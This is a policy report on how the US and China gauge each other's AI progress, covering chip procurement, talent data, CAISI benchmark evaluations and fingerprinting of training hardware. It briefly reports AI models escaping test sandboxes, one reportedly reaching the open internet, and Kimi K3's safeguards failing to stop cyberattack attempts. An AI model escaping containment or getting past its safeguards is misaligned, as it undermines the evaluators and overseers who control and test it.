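Procurement notices have been most informative about chips. An early CSET study of 24 contracts from 2020 found that the PLA was ordering AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. CSET concluded that both a limited crackdown on military suppliers and a full chip embargo would have serious drawbacks, and recommended that Washington collect more open-source intelligence. John Costello, a former White House cyber official now at the data company WireScreen, later traced how military buyers adapted to the controls. Nvidia's A100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 procurement records, more than any other model.

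Costello's evidence includes failed tenders and suppliers that ran short. Buyers turned to intermediaries, shell companies and firms that sell computing as a service, and some notices described servers containing American chips as domestic. The controls evidently hindered the trade without ending it. These disguises also make the records less reliable over time. A search for "A100" in recent notices could find fewer results because the PLA has fewer of the chips, or because its buyers have learned not to name them.

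Nvidia replied that the quantities are tiny, since advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. This is a fair argument against reading the records as evidence that the PLA is training frontier models, but the PLA could still use the chips to run downloaded models, which takes far fewer. A purchase of eight chips could matter to one headquarters without noticeably changing China's total.

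Public notices also omit the most secret purchases, so they are a better guide to what ordinary PLA units want than to the PLA's most advanced systems.

### Patents, company accounts and the register of AI services

Chinese applicants hold 74.2% of the world's AI patents, according to CIW, but American patents receive more than half of the citations in later patents. The Chinese share is high partly because Chinese companies, universities and local governments reward filing. The citations suggest that American inventions have had more influence, though inventors may also cite work in their own language more readily. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing, so patents are a slow way to learn about new models. Recorded Future uses patents to judge how widely AI is spreading, since Chinese inventors file more patents than others for generative AI in industries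 such as software, finance and energy.

Company accounts are more reliable, because investors and auditors read them and false statements can lead to prosecution. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have to report revenue and research spending regularly. MiniMax's prospectus gave a headcount of 385 at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the most important developers, are private and publish no accounts, so outsiders depend on leaks and press reports.

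China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes a list of the generative AI services it has approved for the public. A company must pass a review, largely of its model's output, before its service is listed. The list had 302 services in January 2025, according to Recorded Future. A later count in *China expands global role in artificial intelligence development* put the number in the thousands and attributed about 22% of the filings to organisations with links to the state.

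The register is a good way to find companies that foreign analysts have never heard of and to see which provinces and industries are adopting AI, but a poor way to find the strongest models. It lists a minor customer-service chatbot in the same way as a leading developer's main product. Developers do not need approval for models they keep for internal use, and a secret or military model would never appear. Recorded Future similarly thinks that regulation slows only developers that want public products and is unlikely to hold back work at the frontier.

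### Databases that closed

Foreign researchers have lost access to several Chinese sources since about 2021, and the best-documented loss is of academic papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory says Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to get, so it now counts only articles with an English title or abstract. Chinese is the second most common language in academic publishing, and the observatory advises particular care with its figures for China.

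Most Chinese papers are in CNKI, a commercial database that universities around the world subscribe to. In spring 2023 CNKI suspended foreign access to its collections of dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data, and it cited new Chinese rules on sending data abroad. A 2021 brochure from its American distributor, East View's *China Research Spotlight*, gives an idea of what analysts could once find there:

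- Chinese researchers added more than 4,700 AI-related publications in June 2021 alone.
- The National Natural Science Foundation of China had funded about 40% of the AI articles, which helped to show where state money was going.
- Authors from Tencent had published more than 3,700 articles, and three of the five most prolific AI authors worked there.

Foreign subscribers kept access to the journal articles but lost the dissertations, which were especially useful to analysts. A doctoral student often explains a method at length and names the supervisor, laboratory and grant, which lets an analyst connect a university group with a company or a military institute.

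Foreign access to Chinese company data also shrank at about the same time. Wind, a financial database based in Shanghai, stopped giving some overseas clients details of who owns and controls Chinese companies, according to press reports in May 2023. Qichacha and Tianyancha, two services that republish company registrations, became hard or impossible to use from abroad. Ownership records can link a shell company that buys chips to the firm behind it. These services would also have been among the easiest places to run the ownership checks that the American remote-access rule now calls for.

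The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think-tank reports on the Chinese military and technology, which relied on such sources, had helped prompt the restrictions. Analysts can therefore lose a source by publishing what they found in it. University researchers usually have to show their evidence, so they can't keep a source secret as easily as an intelligence agency can.

The loss of Chinese-language papers probably matters little for judging the best models, because leading Chinese AI researchers publish in English and present at the same conferences as Americans. It matters more for judging military research, industrial uses and the work of provincial institutes.

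### Who builds the models

The author lists on technical reports show who works on a model, and analysts can look up each person's earlier papers. Zegart and Johnston (2025) did this for DeepSeek in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They found profiles for 211 and past employers or universities for 201.

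Of those 201, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American one, 31 of them for just one year. The paper concluded that China can now produce first-rate AI researchers without sending them abroad, and that American universities were training people who then went home.

Some of the records look wrong. The list of American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and a charity for infants. Thirty of the 201 had a latest known affiliation outside China, including one in Panama and one in Poland, which would be odd for people who had just worked on DeepSeek's models. The study also describes Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, but according to published accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and then ran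 a hedge fund in Hangzhou.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex combined papers by different people who share a name, which happens often when a catalogue writes Chinese names in the Latin alphabet. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) describes a way to measure such errors. Researchers established which papers each scholar in groups of 100 had written and compared the result with the catalogue. Zegart and Johnston do not report such a check.

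If many records are mixed up, the study probably overstates how many DeepSeek authors had been to the United States and understates the home-grown share. Correcting the errors would not undermine its main finding and might even strengthen it. It would weaken a second finding, that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. The average author in the data had 61 publications, and a few mistaken identities can raise such an average a lot. Even on the published figures, the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on a comparable OpenAI paper.

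Similar errors can harm people who have nothing to do with AI. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes how OpenAlex's software linked a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese organisation on the US Entity List because their names were alike. The software also linked an American company called Engineering-Physics to a Russian institute for the same reason. An official who relied on the catalogue to screen research partners could have turned away the wrong firm.

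Author lists also include people who are not researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 people, of whom 148 worked only in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had more than one role. The research and engineering group had 105 members on the V2 paper seven months earlier, so it grew by about 40%. Such counts are one of the better available clues to the size of a private company's research staff. But DeepSeek's reports also list people who have left, marked with an asterisk, so an analyst who ignores the asterisks will overcount current staff.

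In June 2026 the Hoover Institution updated its study to include DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers. The number of authors had risen to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier. The median author's citations had risen from 249 to 681. According to the update, this partly reflects how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work, so the increase is weak evidence that the company was hiring better people. Affiliations are missing for almost a quarter of the authors, compared with a tenth in the first study, which found that people without affiliation data had very few publications and were probably junior. If that still holds, many of the authors without affiliation data are recent Chinese graduates, and the true home-grown share is higher than 53.5%.

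### Who stayed in America

Sheehan and Zhuang seem to contradict the Hoover study. They went back to the sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors and found 100 who had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions at the time. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. With a sample of 100, the true share of such researchers who stayed could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%.

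The two studies disagree mostly because they start from different groups of people. The Hoover study began with people who worked on a Chinese company's models, so it was bound to find few who had settled in America. Its data cannot show what fraction of Chinese researchers leave the United States, which the Carnegie study measures directly. But the Carnegie study misses researchers who never went to America, and they make up more than half of DeepSeek's authors with known careers.

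That group seems to be growing. Chinese-born researchers were 29% of the sampled authors at NeurIPS in 2019 and nearly half in 2022, and more of them were staying in China. The United States has kept most of the people it attracted, but the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89% since the 2010s.

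The ten who left may matter more for judging capability than their number suggests. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he returned to China and started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are now among the strongest open-weight models. An analyst who followed a few dozen prominent people would have noticed his move, which would not be visible in a statistic showing that 90% of researchers stayed.

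Talent data is most useful for questions whose answers change slowly. It can show that China no longer depends on American universities for its AI researchers, or that a new company has a strong team before it has released anything. It cannot predict how good the next model will be, because compute and data also matter and equally strong teams can have good or bad years.

### Job advertisements and travel

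Job advertisements reveal plans earlier than publications do. A company that advertises for engineers with experience of Huawei's software shows which chips it expects to use, and one that advertises for data centre staff in a particular city shows where it is building. Analysts can collect advertisements automatically and watch for changes. But companies leave some advertised posts unfilled and recruit their best researchers privately, so a rise in advertisements is better evidence of a new direction than of a larger workforce.

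Specialists learn much of what they know about one another's work through conversation, which has become harder. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, visa delays and suspicion of espionage discouraged Chinese researchers in the United States, and several described customs officers searching the electronic devices of friends or colleagues. In late 2025, the number of daily flights between China and the United States was still less than 30% of what it was before the pandemic.

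China has also limited travel by its AI specialists. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they might disclose confidential information or be detained by American officials. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports.

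Travel restrictions make career data harder to interpret. If a Chinese researcher stays at DeepSeek in 2026, the reason may be the work, the pay or the lack of a passport, and analysts can't tell which from an author list. The restrictions also make it less likely that a foreign colleague will hear informally at a conference that a training run has failed. But they offer some evidence too, since a government that stops a company's staff from travelling probably thinks they know something worth protecting.

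## Testing the models a rival releases

A developer that publishes a model can hardly hide how good it is. Most of China's leading developers publish their weights, so CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, can download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers. Such tests give outsiders their most direct evidence of capability. They can continue even if the US sells China nothing, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights.

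### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published a test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It used nine benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) in five domains. Two are held-out tests, which developers should not have been able to train on. One is PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

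| Domain | Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
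| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4's cyber score is an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of those tasks.

A plain average of these percentages would be misleading, since a point gained on a hard test means more than a point gained on an easy one. CAISI instead adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students and exam questions on one scale. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. On CAISI's scale the formula is:

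chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five domains equally.

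GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it succeeds about 93% of the time. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds is probably between 11 and 18.

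The benchmark totals show smaller differences. On the cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 scored 32%, which gives GPT-5.5 about five times the odds of success. No other test on which GPT-5.5 scored below 100% has a larger ratio. Smaller differences are partly to be expected, because each benchmark contains some tasks that both models find trivial and others that neither can do, and these bring the totals closer. But the method also assumes that a stronger model is stronger by the same factor on every task. That doesn't describe V4 well, since it equals GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and trails it by 39 percentage points on the cyber tasks.

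CAISI converts points into months by finding when American models were at the same level. V4's closest match is GPT-5, which was about eight months old. If GPT-5 scores about 800, American models gained nearly 60 points a month over that period, so a margin of 28 points equals only about half a month.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek seems to have reported its figures honestly, since CAISI got the same result on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of the gap differ because they come from different tests.

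V4 scores within five points of Opus 4.6 on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks and beats it on four of those six. It is 14 to 17 points behind on the other three (PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber tasks). DeepSeek's report leaves those three out, and an analyst who had only the other six would agree with DeepSeek's assessment of V4.

Public benchmarks tend to favour the developer because their questions circulate online and can end up in training data, and because developers can practise on similar tasks. A developer also chooses which results to publish. But secrecy does not fully explain V4's weak results, because the cyber benchmark is public. V4 may be worse at long tasks that involve unfamiliar problems.

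### Objections to the method

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, so a sceptic could suspect it of choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, encouraged this suspicion when it released its first study of DeepSeek in September 2025. He announced that the report showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks before it saw V4's results. A third of the benchmarks are mathematics tests on which V4 did nearly as well as GPT-5.5, which is some evidence that CAISI did not choose the set to make DeepSeek look bad.

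The commitment leaves a gap, because a set of tests can favor American models even if nobody chose it for that reason. Outsiders also cannot inspect PortBench, although CAISI plans to publish a detailed description. Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but readers then have to trust the tester.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that it is a mistake to measure gaps over time by judging all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. CAISI partly avoids this by adding harder tests as models improve and using models that have taken both old and new tests to link the results. But it still gives mathematics a fifth of the weight, and GPT-5.5 and V4 both score at least 96% on all three mathematics tests, so those tests reveal little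 about the gap between the two models.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. CAISI limits the tokens a model may use on each task, which could lower the scores of models that need to reason at length. It also follows the developer's recommended settings, which can affect scores. For example, when it tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt from the developer.

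### From DeepSeek V3.1 to Kimi K3

CAISI's first study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best of the three. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly more than GPT-5, but 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. DeepSeek's V4 was similarly uneven five months later.

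CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that Zhipu's model, released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months, compared with eight for V4. In cyber skills it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. Zhipu had described its model as falling between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

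The apparent improvement from eight months to six may be partly due to a change in the tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, where V4 had done especially badly, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On the software and science tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on cyber tasks.

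Relative costs changed more clearly. In September 2025, NIST reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A government that tracked only the capability gap would have missed this change, which matters because price strongly affects which models businesses adopt.

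The test of Kimi K3 was a joint effort with Britain. On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot had released the model as a service, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the results of two cyber tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32, in an attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
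| ExploitBench tasks, of 41, on which the model gained full code execution | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Full code execution lets an attacker run any program on the target machine, the most serious result of an exploit. Zero successes in 41 tasks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best American models. The simulated network has no defenders, and the testers set no penalty for triggering alarms, so an attack on a well-protected company would be harder.

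The testers switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its overall cyber score has a wider margin of error than those of other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI and CAISI say they ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The weights were not yet public, which probably limited their testing.

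### Other estimates of the gap

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the main private counterpart to CAISI's scale. It also combines many benchmarks through a statistical model of ability and difficulty, but it uses overall benchmark scores, including some that others published. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Epoch put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. In December, 80,000 Hours gave a similar figure of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

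The British institute estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This is not a direct measure of the gap between China and the United States. The distinction matters little while the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it would matter if an American company published a stronger one or if more Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs.

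*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that proprietary models reached earlier. The newest figure is for Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on that date.

| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
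| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, by July 2026 | Open models with closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, by November 2026 | GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with proprietary models | 93 days |

The 93-day lag can be consistent with the large gap in another recent comparison. Tom's Hardware reports that K3.1 Pro scores 47 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, scores 65. A lag in days measures how long ago American models performed as well as the Chinese model does now. If the leaders have since made a large jump, the gap in points grows at once, while the lag in days hardly changes. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its tests, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added ones.

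The AI commentator thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, although the model got a great deal of attention in July as a sign that China was catching up. He put it at least four months behind the leading closed models, and most likely six. He also expected it to be less useful in practice than its benchmark scores suggested.

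All of these estimates put China behind. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, found that this agreement has not settled what to do about it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

### What tests of released models miss

Testing released models gives only a lower bound on a country's capability. A developer may finish a stronger model months before releasing it, or never release it, and an army would not publish a version adapted for its own use. American companies hold models back too, so the gap between the best unreleased American and Chinese models could be wider or narrower than the one CAISI measures.

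Tests may understate what even a released model can do, as the effect of Zhipu's special prompt shows. The owner of an open-weight model can also train it further or strip out its safeguards, whereas CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can also differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

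Tests can also overstate a model's ability. A model trained on public benchmarks will score better on them than it performs at work, and one that gets online during a test may find the answers there. In an August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) cite a researcher's report that Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet.

Models that companies offer only as a service are harder to test. Alibaba has long published the weights of many Qwen models, but it did not release those of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 by downloading the weights, without using the developers' services. To test Qwen4-Max, it would have to send its questions to Alibaba's computers, where Alibaba could read the private ones. CAISI could not be sure that other customers were getting the same model, and Alibaba could close its account.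 If other Chinese developers did the same with their models, foreign governments would lose much of their best evidence, and no change in export policy would restore it.

### How much of a score comes from distillation

A benchmark also cannot show how a model acquired its abilities. American companies can see from their logs that distillation happens, but not how much it improves a model. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to estimate this. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's calculation that, with about 16 times as much training compute, the United States should be about 13 months ahead of China. Epoch's index shows a lead of about 6.5 months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

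The calculation implies that effective training compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by gains in efficiency, grows about 13-fold a year at the frontier. If it grew eightfold, the expected lead would be 16 months, and if it grew thirtyfold, about 10 months, and the share due to distillation would change too. IFP calculates that share by subtraction, so the share also includes everything else that helps Chinese developers, such as better algorithms or more rented chips than analysts know about.

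K3's uneven results might be another clue to how it was trained. The Decoder suggests that K3 is strong in general but weak in cyber attacks because it learned largely from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. This is plausible, but CAISI found the reverse in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in cyber skills than overall. Zhipu had switched to less restricted American models when Claude's safeguards hindered it, which could explain the difference. But in 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's models had the same weakness as K3, possibly because they had less training in cyber tasks.

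Whether a model's score comes from distillation doesn't change what the model can do today, but it does affect how quickly the next one will improve if American companies block the accounts used to distil their models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, says that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3's performance but explains nowhere near all of it, and gives more credit to the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters.

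### Inferring the chips from the model

Published weights can also provide evidence about the chips a developer used, which developers often do not disclose. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found no usable sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of them.

Will DePue found his signs of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models by examining the weights themselves. He published the results on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The method works in four steps:

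1. Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. A generator produces them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed and settings always give the same sequence.
2. The software divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so the number of cores determines where each number lands.
3. Training changes most of the numbers but not all of them. Rows reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data can keep their original values, and other weights keep a faint resemblance to theirs.
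4. DePue searches through seeds and chip layouts for a combination that reproduces the surviving values.

In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 48 workers share a job and one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 workers share it, the same numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, have 132 cores. Among the newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

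The six models that match Blackwell chips come from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, whose earlier models match Hopper. The evidence for a match is strong. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

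DePue then repeated the process on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows in DeepSeek's V4-Flash, and an older H100 reproduced the surviving rows of V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. Tong, Wang and colleagues had already found, in *SeedPrints* (2025), that biases from a model's random starting values persist and can identify the seed.

The result fits an earlier accusation by the US government. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, cited US intelligence earlier in 2026 when he accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips. The Decoder identifies the chip as the GB300, and K3 matches the GB200 or GB300. Outsiders can rarely check a claim based on secret intelligence in this way.

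The method has several limits:

- It identifies the chip that created the starting values. A developer could in principle start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another, although that would be unusual for a large run.
- An AMD chip with some of its cores switched off could produce the same layout. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models.
- It does not show where the chips were. Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad when these models came out, as far as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* could tell.
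- It works only on published weights, so it cannot reveal anything about Qwen4-Max.

DePue also estimated the size of each training run from the model's size and the amount of training data, and got about 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips running for two to three months. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. But The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the weights cannot be used to confirm the assumptions behind these estimates and that the researchers are not confident in them. If the estimates are right, the largest run used the equivalent of about 7,000 H100s, less than 6% of what ChinaTalk thinks all Chinese developers use for training. Experiments before the final run would add to this.

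The readings also help interpret capability scores. Unemployment Labs found that K3.1 Pro started from the same seed as K3, so it may be a more refined K3. If so, Moonshot's latest gains did not require another full training run, and losing access to rented Blackwell chips would not yet have affected those gains. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper chips.

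Now that the method is public, developers can defeat it by creating the starting values on an ordinary processor or overwriting the unused rows before publishing the weights.

### Trouble at CAISI

CAISI is small and has had trouble keeping a director. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, described the turnover in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August 2026. The administration removed Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, in April after four days in charge. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, took over temporarily.

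Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP also cited press reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing some model assessments, and that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify both by 1 September. He also complained that CAISI no longer publishes findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the White House told it to in the AI Action Plan. CAISI's published reports support his complaint. In December 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, but its reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 have no section on censorship or propaganda.

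Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and his claim about blocked assessments rests on journalists' accounts. CAISI also kept working during the turmoil and published the joint test of K3 within days of Fall's resignation. But if officials did hold back reports, readers cannot tell which models those reports covered or whether the results were better or worse for China than the published ones. CAISI's practice of fixing its benchmarks in advance does not prevent selective publication, because it governs only the choice of tests.

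## How China follows American AI

American companies rarely publish the weights of their best models, so no Chinese agency can test GPT-6 Astra the way CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4. But American companies, courts and officials publish a great deal about AI in English, which most Chinese AI researchers can read. The Chinese government also employs far more people than the American government to read what foreigners publish about science.

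### A state system for reading foreign science

According to William Hannas, a former CIA officer, and Huey-Meei Chang, both at Georgetown's CSET, China began a programme soon after 1949 to obtain enough foreign technology to catch up with the advanced nations (Hannas and Chang, 2019). It sent students abroad, invited foreign experts and set up outreach offices in its ministries. It also began to monitor the world's scientific literature, which it now does around the clock.

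Chinese specialists call this monitoring science and technology intelligence. Hannas and Chang's later work for CSET puts its staff at about 100,000, including collectors of open material, analysts and field operatives. The system dates back to statutes of 1958 and supported China's development of nuclear weapons. Its best-known body, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, answers to the science ministry, but separate organisations do similar work at every level of government. They measure their output and consult the "customers" who use it. China's top leaders rely on the results for national decisions.

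The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence", which may help explain why Chinese officials turn to open sources first. American agencies mostly use open sources to support classified reporting.

China also has science and technology diplomats at its embassies and consulates in 52 countries, according to *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021). They track breakthroughs in their host countries and look for investments that Chinese companies could make there.

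The figure of 100,000 covers all of science, and Hannas and Chang do not say how many of them follow AI. It is also little evidence of how accurate their work is. Much of the system exists to acquire foreign technology, so many of its staff may be looking for methods to copy rather than judging how far ahead OpenAI is. Hannas and Chang want Washington to build a national centre for the same kind of analysis, which gives them a reason to stress the contrast between the two countries. Hannas told a House hearing in 2023 that American monitoring of foreign science was "frankly pathetic", according to The Washington Times (2023). He thought it worse than useless because it led people to believe somebody was doing the job.

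### What a Chinese analyst can read

The richest source is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives some of the results that Anthropic reported:

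- Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5.
- In tests that mostly could not be solved without escaping a weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), it did so 3.1% of the time. Mythos 5 had done so 39% of the time.

The system card also has figures for biology. In one exercise, teams of specialists worked with the model for up to 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. An analyst in Beijing could get a fair idea of how fast Anthropic's models were improving by comparing such figures from one release to the next.

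Most of the American evidence on chips is also public. Chinese analysts can read Nvidia's accounts, the Supermicro indictment and Jensen Huang's Senate testimony. They can look up the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's records, which include very few Chinese sites. They can learn where American enforcement is weak because the Commerce Department published its auditors' report on end-use checks.

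Accidental releases are another source of information. In late March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly released nearly 2,000 source files, over 500,000 lines of code, for Claude Code, its programming tool. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a Chinese article on the leak, which cites a security researcher's view that the leak shortened the time rivals would need to catch up. The files did not include the weights of the model behind the tool, so they were more useful for building a competing product than for measuring Claude's capabilities.

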